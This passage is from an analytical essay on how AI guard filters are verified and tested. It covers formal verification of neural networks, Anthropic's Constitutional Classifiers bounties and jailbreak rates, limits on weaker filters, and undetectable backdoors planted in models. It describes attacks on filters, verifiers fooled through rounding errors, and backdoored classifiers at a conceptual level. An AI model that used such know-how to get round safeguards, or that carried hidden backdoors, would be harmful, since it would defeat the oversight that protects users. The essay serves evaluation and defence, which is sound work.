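Once the verifier has assumed the sign of every unit's sum, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which computers can solve quickly. But each unit whose sign is not yet known can double the number of cases, so n units can produce 2^n cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which can produce about 2 × 10^90 cases. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so computer scientists expect that no method will be fast on every network.

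Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never greater than (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. This gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2.

When we add these, x₁ and x₂ cancel, leaving y ≤ 1 without splitting any units. Linear bound propagation succeeds here because it expresses each bound in terms of the inputs, which interval propagation does not do. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true functions build up, so the verifier still has to split some units. It then recomputes the bounds for each case, which often determines the signs of many other units.

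### What Reluplex proved, and how long it took

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It lets a unit's output differ temporarily from the value its input determines, and corrects these mismatches one at a time. It splits a unit into cases only after correcting it five times. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, the resulting tighter bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

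General-purpose solvers did badly by comparison. On eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours, Z3 (the solver behind Blain's COBALT) answered none, and the best of the others answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Realistic properties took much longer:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for 42 networks in each version | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
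| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks; ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | Proved for 1 network; violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: advise "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network checked | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | Ran out of time on the 1 network checked | – |
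| Large vertical separation after "weak left": advise only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by the 1 network checked | 11 hours |

The violation in the last row was a real fault. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice differed from the original table's. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The 35 networks that could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice turned out to be acceptable, and the property needed correcting instead. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rate further turning higher even when the intruder is far away. A verifier can show that a network and a property conflict, but people have to decide which is wrong. For ACAS Xu they could compare against the old table, but most AI guards have no such reference.

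Proving these properties also doesn't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. That would require a model of how both aircraft move over time, which Katz and colleagues left to future work.

Reluplex also checked a property that can be stated without any knowledge of flying. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if changing each number in x by at most δ never changes the advice. At one of five arbitrary points, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice, and about ten minutes to prove that no change of up to 0.025 would. At another point, it took four hours to rule out changes of up to 0.1. Local robustness has since become the usual property to prove about networks that take pictures or text as input, because stating it requires only an example input and a distance.

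### VNN-COMP, nine years later

VNN-COMP, an annual competition between programs that verify neural networks, still includes ACAS Xu. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each combination. They proved the property in 139 and found violations in 47. The 186 include the cases on which Reluplex had run out of time. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with case splitting, runs on graphics processors, and often settled a combination in about two seconds. A two-person team had Claude Code write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months.

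The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winner proved all 18 of the network's properties. This is enormous progress for the algorithms, but the properties are much narrower than those for ACAS Xu. Each states that the label of one picture stays the same under small changes to some or all of its 150,528 pixel values, so a proof covers only that picture and slightly altered versions of it. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so engineers can describe a whole class of encounters by giving a range for each input.

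Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. Their attention mechanism multiplies values that all depend on the input, and straight-line bounds fit these products less well. The competition's two image transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% of images correctly, because their designers used fewer layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. The allowed change was one step on the 255-step brightness scale. The winner proved 123 of 200 properties.

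Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200, but this is hard to check. The designers had removed most pictures with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. The judges also penalised ACT for ten wrong or unsupported answers on other tasks.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sought guarantees about an actual language model, the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers. The researchers allowed small changes to these numbers and checked whether the model's behaviour stayed the same. By their calibration, typical changes were 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantee did not cover a prompt that differed by even one word. The results for several layers are also weaker evidence than a proof about ACAS Xu, because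 they rely on an error estimate from sampling, enlarged by a safety factor. On a 355-million-parameter version, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. A search for counterexamples suggested that the guarantee might hold in as many as 90.9% of cases.

The smaller of these two versions of GPT-2 has fewer parameters than VGGNet16, so size is only part of the difficulty, even though current language models are thousands of times larger than either. A useful guarantee about a language model would have to cover a vast range of prompts, and no existing method covers more than the inputs very close to a single prompt.

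### No formula for harmful text

One of the competition's tasks, safeNLP, uses two tiny text classifiers that resemble AI guards. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions that could lead a chatbot to give dangerous advice. Ladner and colleagues suggest that verified models of this kind could screen the inputs to larger systems.

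The task's designers made several variants of each sentence by changing characters or words, or by having a language model rephrase it. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turned every variant into a point in a 30-dimensional space, and the designers drew the smallest box that contained all the variants of a sentence. The property to verify is that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. Two tools proved or disproved all 1,080 properties, and only 418 held, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to be robust inside such boxes.

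Neither a violation nor a proof translates easily into a statement about text. A violation may be harmless because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence a person could type, and a proof may not cover a dangerous rewording because a version in another language or a home-made code could fall outside the box. The verified classifier has about 4,000 parameters. Sentence-BERT, which is far larger and does most of the interpretation of the text, belongs to the unverified trusted base.

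In ACAS Xu, "the intruder is directly ahead" can be written as a range of angles. Nobody knows how to define "this text would help someone make a weapon" numerically in this way. If someone could write a formula that picked out all harmful text, developers could use it as the filter and would not need a trained network. Developers could instead use another trained classifier to define harm, but the proof would then show only that two opaque networks agree. Developers of real filters therefore rely on examples and on people paid to attack the filters.

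### Proofs over real numbers, networks on real chips

A well-stated property can still fail on the machine that runs the network, because most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, while a processor stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Because of this rounding, two chips that add the same numbers in different orders can get different results. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 equals 0, because the processor rounds 10^16 + 1 to 10^16, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 equals 1.

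Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit these errors. They searched systematically for inputs that violated a robustness claim a verifier had supposedly proved, and found such inputs for an ordinary trained network. They also built networks that caused another verifier to give wrong results. Reluplex has this weakness too, because it uses floating-point arithmetic to avoid running at least ten times slower with exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one in a million, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

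Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even a verifier that controls its own rounding errors can correctly bound the output of the ideal network and still be wrong about the deployed one. They built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier the researchers tested gave wrong results for these networks.

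For example, a unit that computes the sum above always outputs 1 in exact arithmetic, but might output 0 on a particular chip. If the network misbehaves only when that unit outputs 0, a proof in exact arithmetic would rule out misbehaviour that could still occur on the chip.

In an honestly trained network, rounding errors are usually tiny, and a proof with a wide margin would probably still hold despite them. The margin offers much less protection if the maker wants the guard to fail, because they can design the network to amplify the errors. A proof that covered the deployed arithmetic would solve the problem, but Szász and colleagues show that it would take considerably more computation.

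Verifiers have ordinary bugs as well. In VNN-COMP 2026, judges recorded wrong or unsupported answers from 8 of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. For most tasks nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the judges accept "proved" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Before this year's rules, rounding tolerances could have led them to accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same property. Anyone who relies on such a proof has to include the verifier in the trusted base. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, as Isabelle checks the proofs about seL4.

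### Shorter proofs from better understanding

These verifiers don't use any explanation of why a network gives its answers. They treat the network as a large set of inequalities and work through the cases. This succeeds for ACAS Xu because the network is small, and for VGGNet16 because the property covers so little. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether understanding a network could replace some of that casework.

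"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This proves an average accuracy of 99.92% and takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations.

The researchers then worked out how the networks do the task. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The attention mechanism gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so the largest one dominates, and the network then copies whatever it is attending to.

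This explanation makes a shorter proof possible. The proof checks only sequences that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. It then uses the worst of these cases to derive a bound for sequences with more different numbers. The calculation takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. Relying on more of the explanation reduces the calculation to about 2^21 operations, but the guarantee drops to 70.2%.

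The guarantees get weaker because the explanation is incomplete. Parts of the network look like random noise, and a proof that doesn't check them case by case has to assume that they combine in the most damaging way. In some versions of the proof, this assumption reduced the guaranteed accuracy to almost nothing. Gross and colleagues found that explanations that matched the network more closely gave better guarantees. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a later result for networks trained on a group theory problem, where a more detailed explanation improved the guarantee without lengthening the proof.

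Depth makes the noise a much bigger problem. Suppose that each layer can multiply the error it receives by K and adds an error δ of its own. The bound on the error after layer l is then

ε_l ≤ K·ε_(l−1) + δ.

If K is 2, the bound on an error from the first layer grows about a millionfold over the next 20 layers, even if the actual error stays small.

People also had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a general method that starts from a crosscoder, a trained tool that breaks a network's activity into features people can often interpret. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for some individual layers but not for the whole model. According to the paper, the method is not yet practical for large models.

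### What this means for an opaque guard

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess explanations of a network. Each proof rests on a theorem that, for any network, the calculation produces a number no higher than the network's true accuracy. A mistaken explanation therefore weakens the guarantee but, rounding errors aside, does not make it false. An assessor who has to vouch for a guard could take an explanation from a vendor they distrust, run the calculation on the guard's weights and rely on the result. The method does not help if the guard's maker keeps the weights secret.

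If nobody can explain how a guard works, an assessor cannot verify it by trying every input instead. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens. Without some understanding of the network, the assessor can only run tests and make claims about inputs very close to particular examples.

A compact proof would not be enough to keep out an attacker either, because it bounds average accuracy. The 95.3% guarantee allows the network to be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and an attacker would look for those. A guarantee for every input, like the ones for ACAS Xu, would be much more useful for a guard but is much harder to get.

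Developers can also design a network to be easier to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes this approach after attempts to find checkable mechanisms in existing models failed. It aims to verify narrow claims, not whole language models. One such claim is that part of a model makes the same decision as a short program on every input in a stated domain.

Training for provability can reduce a network's accuracy. One of the VNN-COMP 2026 image classifiers trained this way labelled 57% of its test pictures correctly. A verifier could prove that its label would stay correct under changes of up to 8 brightness steps for only 35% of the pictures. A drone's collision-avoidance system can be simple because it has five inputs and five possible answers. A filter that lost a comparable share of its accuracy would either block many harmless questions or let many dangerous ones through.

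## Red-teaming a learned filter: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Developers have no precise definition of dangerous text, so they cannot prove that a filter blocks it. Instead, they attack the filter and count the failures. Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from such tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter weapons-related text.

### From written rules to a trained filter

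*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The researchers wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary English. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers for each category. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating, rewording and disguising them, and had another model invent new attacks. They used this material and a pool of harmless text to train two networks adapted from Claude models.

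The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the main model's answer is cut off. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also cuts off more harmless ones.

Anyone can read the constitution, but it records only what the developers wanted. The networks learned whatever patterns separated the two kinds of example, and those patterns may not match the rules when an input is worded unlike anything in the training data. People can't find these mismatches by reading the weights, so they have to search for them by trying inputs.

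### An invited bounty and a fixed set of attacks

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and about 183 actively took part. Each could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to work on all ten forbidden questions they were given. A language model graded answers against a checklist, and an answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. Participants knew the system's architecture, and most could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

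The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours red-teaming the classifiers, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The interval is wide because the estimate comes from usage logs and participants' own reports. None of the 113 jailbreak reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained more than five acceptable answers, and the best participant got six across several reports.

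The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it as a product. Blocking attackers is much easier when a filter is allowed to refuse that many ordinary requests.

One report did seem to answer all ten questions. An error in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. The researchers excluded this report because the classifier itself had worked. An assessment of the whole containment mechanism should include it, because the harmful text reached the attacker.

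Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the bounty's goal was a universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs detailed, correct help with almost every step of making a weapon. If a weapon took ten independent steps and an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a good answer for each (roughly the best participant's success rate), the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This argument is reasonable for novices, but an expert who is stuck on one step needs only one answer.

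Anthropic then trained cheaper classifiers on a constitution about chemical weapons and tested them automatically. The main test set contained 5,681 attacks built from methods the researchers had kept out of the training data. According to Anthropic, 86% of automated attacks succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

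This was a static test, because the attacks did not change in response to the filter. It is easy to repeat and useful for comparing versions, but 4.4% of 5,681 is still 250 working attacks. A real attacker would drop the ones that failed and develop those that worked. Sharma and colleagues also replayed prompts from the bounty against an improved version, which did better than the prototype. They caution that this result may not be representative, because the participants had aimed their prompts at the prototype. Many published defences that looked strong in static tests have since failed against adaptive attacks.

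### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic next invited the public to attack a version of the chemical-weapons filter for a week. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions in detail, and an automatic grader immediately showed whether each answer passed. By Anthropic's count, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model.

Four participants passed all eight levels, all in the last two of the seven days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another's method borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the method for several questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods were not general enough to count as universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

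The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. A criminal has no automatic grader and would have to try a recipe to find out whether it was correct. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix any gap those users found.

### How to read "no break in H hours"

The bound that nuclear engineers use for tests without a failure gives a first estimate. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate and find none in H hours, we can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/H per hour. For the 4,720 hours of the invited bounty, that is about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours, or one per 1,100 hours if the true effort was at the low end of the researchers' estimate.

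A rate of one break per 1,600 hours would produce two or three breaks in a 3,700-hour challenge. The public found one, or four by the loosest definition, neither of which would be surprising. The two tests are therefore consistent, despite the headlines "nobody broke it" and "someone broke it within a week". The bounty result was weaker than it sounded. At that rate, a hundred people working full time would need two working days on average to find the first break, and they could then share it with everyone else.

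Even this reading is generous, because the public attacked a different version of the filter, with different questions. The calculation also treats every hour as an independent draw from the same distribution, and the timing of the successes is good evidence against that. All four came in the last two days, which would have had a probability of (2/7)^4, or less than 1%, if the challenge's hours had been interchangeable and evenly spread over the week. Participants were probably learning as they went, though Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have increased effort later.

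When Anthropic later retested its first-generation design, successful attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding a universal jailbreak. Because attackers build on their earlier attempts, one expert who keeps going may find an attack that takes thirty hours to prepare, while a thousand people who each try for an hour will mostly repeat the same early failures. Participants averaged about 26 hours each in the invited bounty and about 11 in the public challenge.

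Counting people instead of hours avoids part of this problem. None of the 183 active participants in the bounty succeeded, so with 95% confidence at most 1.6% of similar people would succeed with similar effort. In the public challenge, between 0.3% and 1.2% of participants succeeded, depending on how success is defined. These rates still can't be applied to attackers unlike the participants, such as a state laboratory or a program that can try attacks continuously.

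### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports how Anthropic replaced the two separate classifiers. The old output classifier checked only the answer, and some answers look harmless without the question. The new "exchange" classifier checks both together. This was more robust but took 50% more compute, so the researchers added a first stage that uses less compute, screens every conversation, and passes only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

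In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the main model's own internal activity. The probe costs almost nothing because the model has already computed that activity. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The errors of the probe and the classifier overlapped, but less than those of two ordinary classifiers, probably because the probe uses different information. Combining the probe and the classifier therefore helped more than combining two ordinary classifiers. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

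Participants in new bounties attacked each version. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight. Each answer had to contain at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk breaks | Universal breaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost relative to the first row |
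|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design, retested | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The drop in cost and refusals is large and easy to verify. The gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few breaks. At the first-generation rate, attackers would have found 3.7 high-risk breaks on average in 198,000 queries, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The final system's 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak give an upper bound on the rate of one per 580 hours, which is weaker than the bound from the first bounty.

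The two-stage system shows that red-teaming results depend heavily on who attacks. Its bounty also ended without a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme then found several, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### What would make the evidence better

A fixed definition of success matters most, since the same week of attacks in the public challenge counted as one, two or four breaks depending on the definition used. The grader must also apply that definition well. In the first bounty, the highest-scoring reports mostly collected terms from the checklists without giving usable instructions. In the public challenge, the automatic grader wrongly refused to mark about 1% of submissions.

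Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Assessors may raise the resulting level but not lower it. The scale makes different jailbreaks comparable, but the first score depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that exposes the software flaw Log4Shell, which would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw. A filter's record can therefore improve without any change to the filter, because rival models have become more capable.

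Pay affects how hard people try to break a filter. Anthropic paid $95,000 for the first bounty, about $20 per hour of attack, and most of it went to a few people. Participants could also earn their reward with answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to go further. For the later bounties, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid relatively more for universal attacks and added a bonus for more complete answers. A varied group of attackers also helps, because people with the same training tend to look in the same places.

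Attackers also need enough feedback to adapt. Anthropic now runs an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls to the guarded model and revises its approach based on which requests the filter blocks. A separate program checks whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal. Developers can repeat this test for every new model, though the attacker's abilities limit what it can find.

Developers could also measure how good the testers are at finding flaws. Software engineers sometimes do this by planting known faults in a program before testing it, a technique called fault seeding. For a filter, the developers could train a private copy without examples of certain topics and ask testers to find the gaps. If testers found 15 of 20 planted gaps, we could guess that they also find about three quarters of the natural ones, so three natural discoveries would suggest a total of four. If they found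 only two of the 20, a clean report on the real filter would be very weak evidence that it has no gaps. The estimate holds only if planted gaps are about as hard to find as natural ones, and it does not apply to flaws that a developer has hidden on purpose. Anthropic's two papers on the classifiers report no test of this kind.

Finally, testers have to start again when the filter changes. Sizewell B's 5,000 tests counted because engineers ran them on the final version of the software, but filters for language models seldom have a final version. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model blocked about 85% fewer biology requests after a change Anthropic made in August 2026. Most of the newly allowed requests were probably harmless, and the filter still blocked requests in fields such as virology. But the hours testers spent attacking the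 stricter filter don't count as tests of the looser one.

### Current models and outside testers

Anthropic now uses the same two-stage design to block help with hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes tests by outside contractors:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions its testers did end up with a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, but a second, less capable model had to supply the critical steps.
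- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve either attack or defence. It got useful answers to none of the first group and two of the second.

Anthropic concludes that getting past these safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The results are consistent with this conclusion but cannot establish it. By the formula above, 74 hours without a universal jailbreak rule out only rates higher than about one per 25 hours, and the first-generation filter took a successful attacker 27 hours on average. Gray Swan's result of zero out of 100 is compatible with a success rate of up to 3% on similar questions.

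False alarms now disrupt users less. On most interfaces, a request that the filter flags goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic can therefore use a wider safety margin, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless.

Government testers have had more success than the bounties. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes Anthropic's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The testers built a system that improved attacks automatically, and it turned a weak attack into a universal jailbreak. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that both organizations attacked several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that Anthropic changed the architecture as a result. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method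 that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Specialists also need far less time than the bounty totals suggest. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that his team at AISI had broken every leading model it tested, and that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes the same roughly 40-fold improvement. In May 2026, the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). These tests covered different systems and used different definitions of success, so their times can't be compared directly with the 1,736-hour figure. But they are a good reason to distrust any total of red-teaming hours reported without a description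 of who did the work.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI researchers tested two versions of that model's hacking safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's own summary, and it doesn't give the testing hours, methods or success rates. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted twin of Fable 5.1, before release. AISI, which has the strongest published record of breaking filters, therefore had not tested Mythos 5.1 when Fable 5.1 became available to the public.

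### A theorem about filters weaker than their model

More training and more attackers cannot remove every gap. Ball and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models an attacker can easily produce harmful prompts that no much faster filter can tell from harmless ones. For any such filter F,

Pr[F blocks a harmful prompt] − Pr[F blocks a harmless prompt] ≈ 0,

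where the attacker draws the harmful prompts from one distribution and the harmless ones come from another that looks the same to F. If the filter blocks 0.05% of these harmless prompts, it also blocks only about 0.05% of the harmful ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take at least a chosen amount of time to solve, however many processors work on them. Cryptographers have convincing candidates, but nobody has proved that any is as hard as it seems. If such puzzles exist, the meaning of a text can depend on a calculation that the model has time to finish and the filter does not. Ball and colleagues derive a related barrier for filters on outputs.

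The theorem matters for commercial filters because they nearly always use less computing power than the model they guard. A filter that used as much would double the cost of each answer. But the theorem does not rule out every filter. It does not cover one with as much computing power as the model. A filter can also block harmful prompts together with their harmless lookalikes, which does little harm if ordinary users rarely send anything like them. And the theorem concerns filters that treat the model as a black box, whereas Anthropic's probe reads the model's internal activity and so benefits from calculations the model has already done. The theorem does not settle whether that activity reliably reveals a harmful request, so that has to be tested by experiment.

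Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot align an AI by putting intelligence in the model and judgement in an outside filter. This conclusion follows if alignment means a guarantee against every attack. But an operator needs to know how often real attackers will succeed against a particular filter, and the theorem does not estimate that.

### Costly, noticed and quickly repaired

Anthropic does not expect its classifiers to be perfect, but it argues that an imperfect filter is still worth having if jailbreaks take a lot of effort to find and the company notices and fixes them quickly. Faster repair can greatly reduce how long a filter is vulnerable, even if the filter is no harder to break. Suppose that attackers find a new universal jailbreak 30 days after each repair, on average. If Anthropic takes 15 days to notice and fix it, attackers can bypass the filter a third of the time.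 If it takes one day, they can bypass the filter about 3% of the time.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* quotes the company's statement that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. By 12 June, researchers at Amazon had reported a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The new classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often.

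The repair took less than three weeks, and the model was offline for most of that time, so nobody could use the gap. Anthropic could not realistically withdraw its main product for every new jailbreak. The company also says that weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers had shown, and that all jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by then were minor. Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) describes one of them in more serious terms, reporting that a researcher extracted cyberattack manuals and chemical processes within two days of release. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right without a severity scale that both sides accept.

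A break is harder to notice than to repair. Searching for a jailbreak is conspicuous because it takes many attempts. Participants in the last bounty made 198,000 and found one high-risk break. A company that watches for accounts with many blocked requests therefore has a good chance of catching an attacker during the search. Once the attacker succeeds, the filter no longer blocks their requests, and the company has to rely on other monitoring or on someone reporting the method. Unlike Amazon's researchers, who had good reason to report their method, a criminal would want to keep it secret.

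Repair also helps more against hackers, who usually need to use the model repeatedly, than against someone who wants a weapon recipe and can save it the first time they get it.

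## Guards that may contain a planted flaw

Anthropic paid people to attack its filters and find accidental flaws. A buyer or regulator may instead have to check a guard for flaws that its maker planted and hopes they will miss. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an early version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

### A compiler that hides its own sabotage

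Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled Unix's login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have found this trick, so he added a second, which inserted both tricks into the new compiler whenever the altered one compiled its own source. Thompson could then delete both from the source, because compiling the clean source with the altered compiler would produce another altered compiler.

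Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* recounts that Thompson used a rigged compiler to log in to an experimental victim's system as administrator without a password. The victim never noticed, even after examining the machine code, because the compiler had also rigged the tool used to read it. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

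Wheeler (2009) showed in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that there is a defence, although security specialists had long assumed there was none. Suppose a supplier provides a compiler and its source code, and says that the compiler was built from that source by compiling itself. The buyer also has an unrelated compiler from someone else.

1. The buyer compiles the source with the unrelated compiler. The resulting program has different machine code from the supplier's, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave in the same way.
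2. The buyer uses this new program to compile the same source again.
3. The buyer compares the result with the supplier's compiler, bit by bit. If the supplier was honest and the build process is repeatable, the two are identical.

Sabotage could survive this comparison only if the unrelated compiler contained the same trick, aimed at the same target. The buyer can therefore use an imperfect compiler, as long as the saboteur has not tampered with it. A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source, and people can then look for sabotage by reading the source.

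A trained network has no source in this sense. The closest equivalent is the training data, the training program and the random numbers that set the starting weights. A buyer who had all three could in principle repeat the training and compare the weights, though this would cost as much as the original training, and the arithmetic would have to be done in exactly the same order. A match would show only that the network was produced from that data, program and set of random numbers. Nobody can read millions of training examples and work out what the network will do with an unusual input.

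Training a second network independently doesn't help much either. Two honest developers who start from different random numbers get different weights, and their networks disagree on some inputs. A difference between networks is therefore weaker evidence of sabotage than an unexplained difference is for compilers.

### What makes a backdoor undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem can be much worse for networks than for compilers. It describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate network, but keeps a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application so that the bank approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

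For a guard that either allows or blocks each request, the definition works as follows. An honest training program produces a guard h. The dishonest maker's program produces a guard h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the maker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test T that runs in a reasonable time,

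Pr[T accuses h̃] − Pr[T accuses h] ≈ 0.

A test that runs in reasonable time can flag every guard or none, but it cannot flag sabotaged guards noticeably more often than unsabotaged ones. As is usual in cryptography, "reasonable time" means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An assessor with unlimited computing power could still find the backdoor.

The definition has a black-box version and a white-box version, depending on which kind of access the test has.

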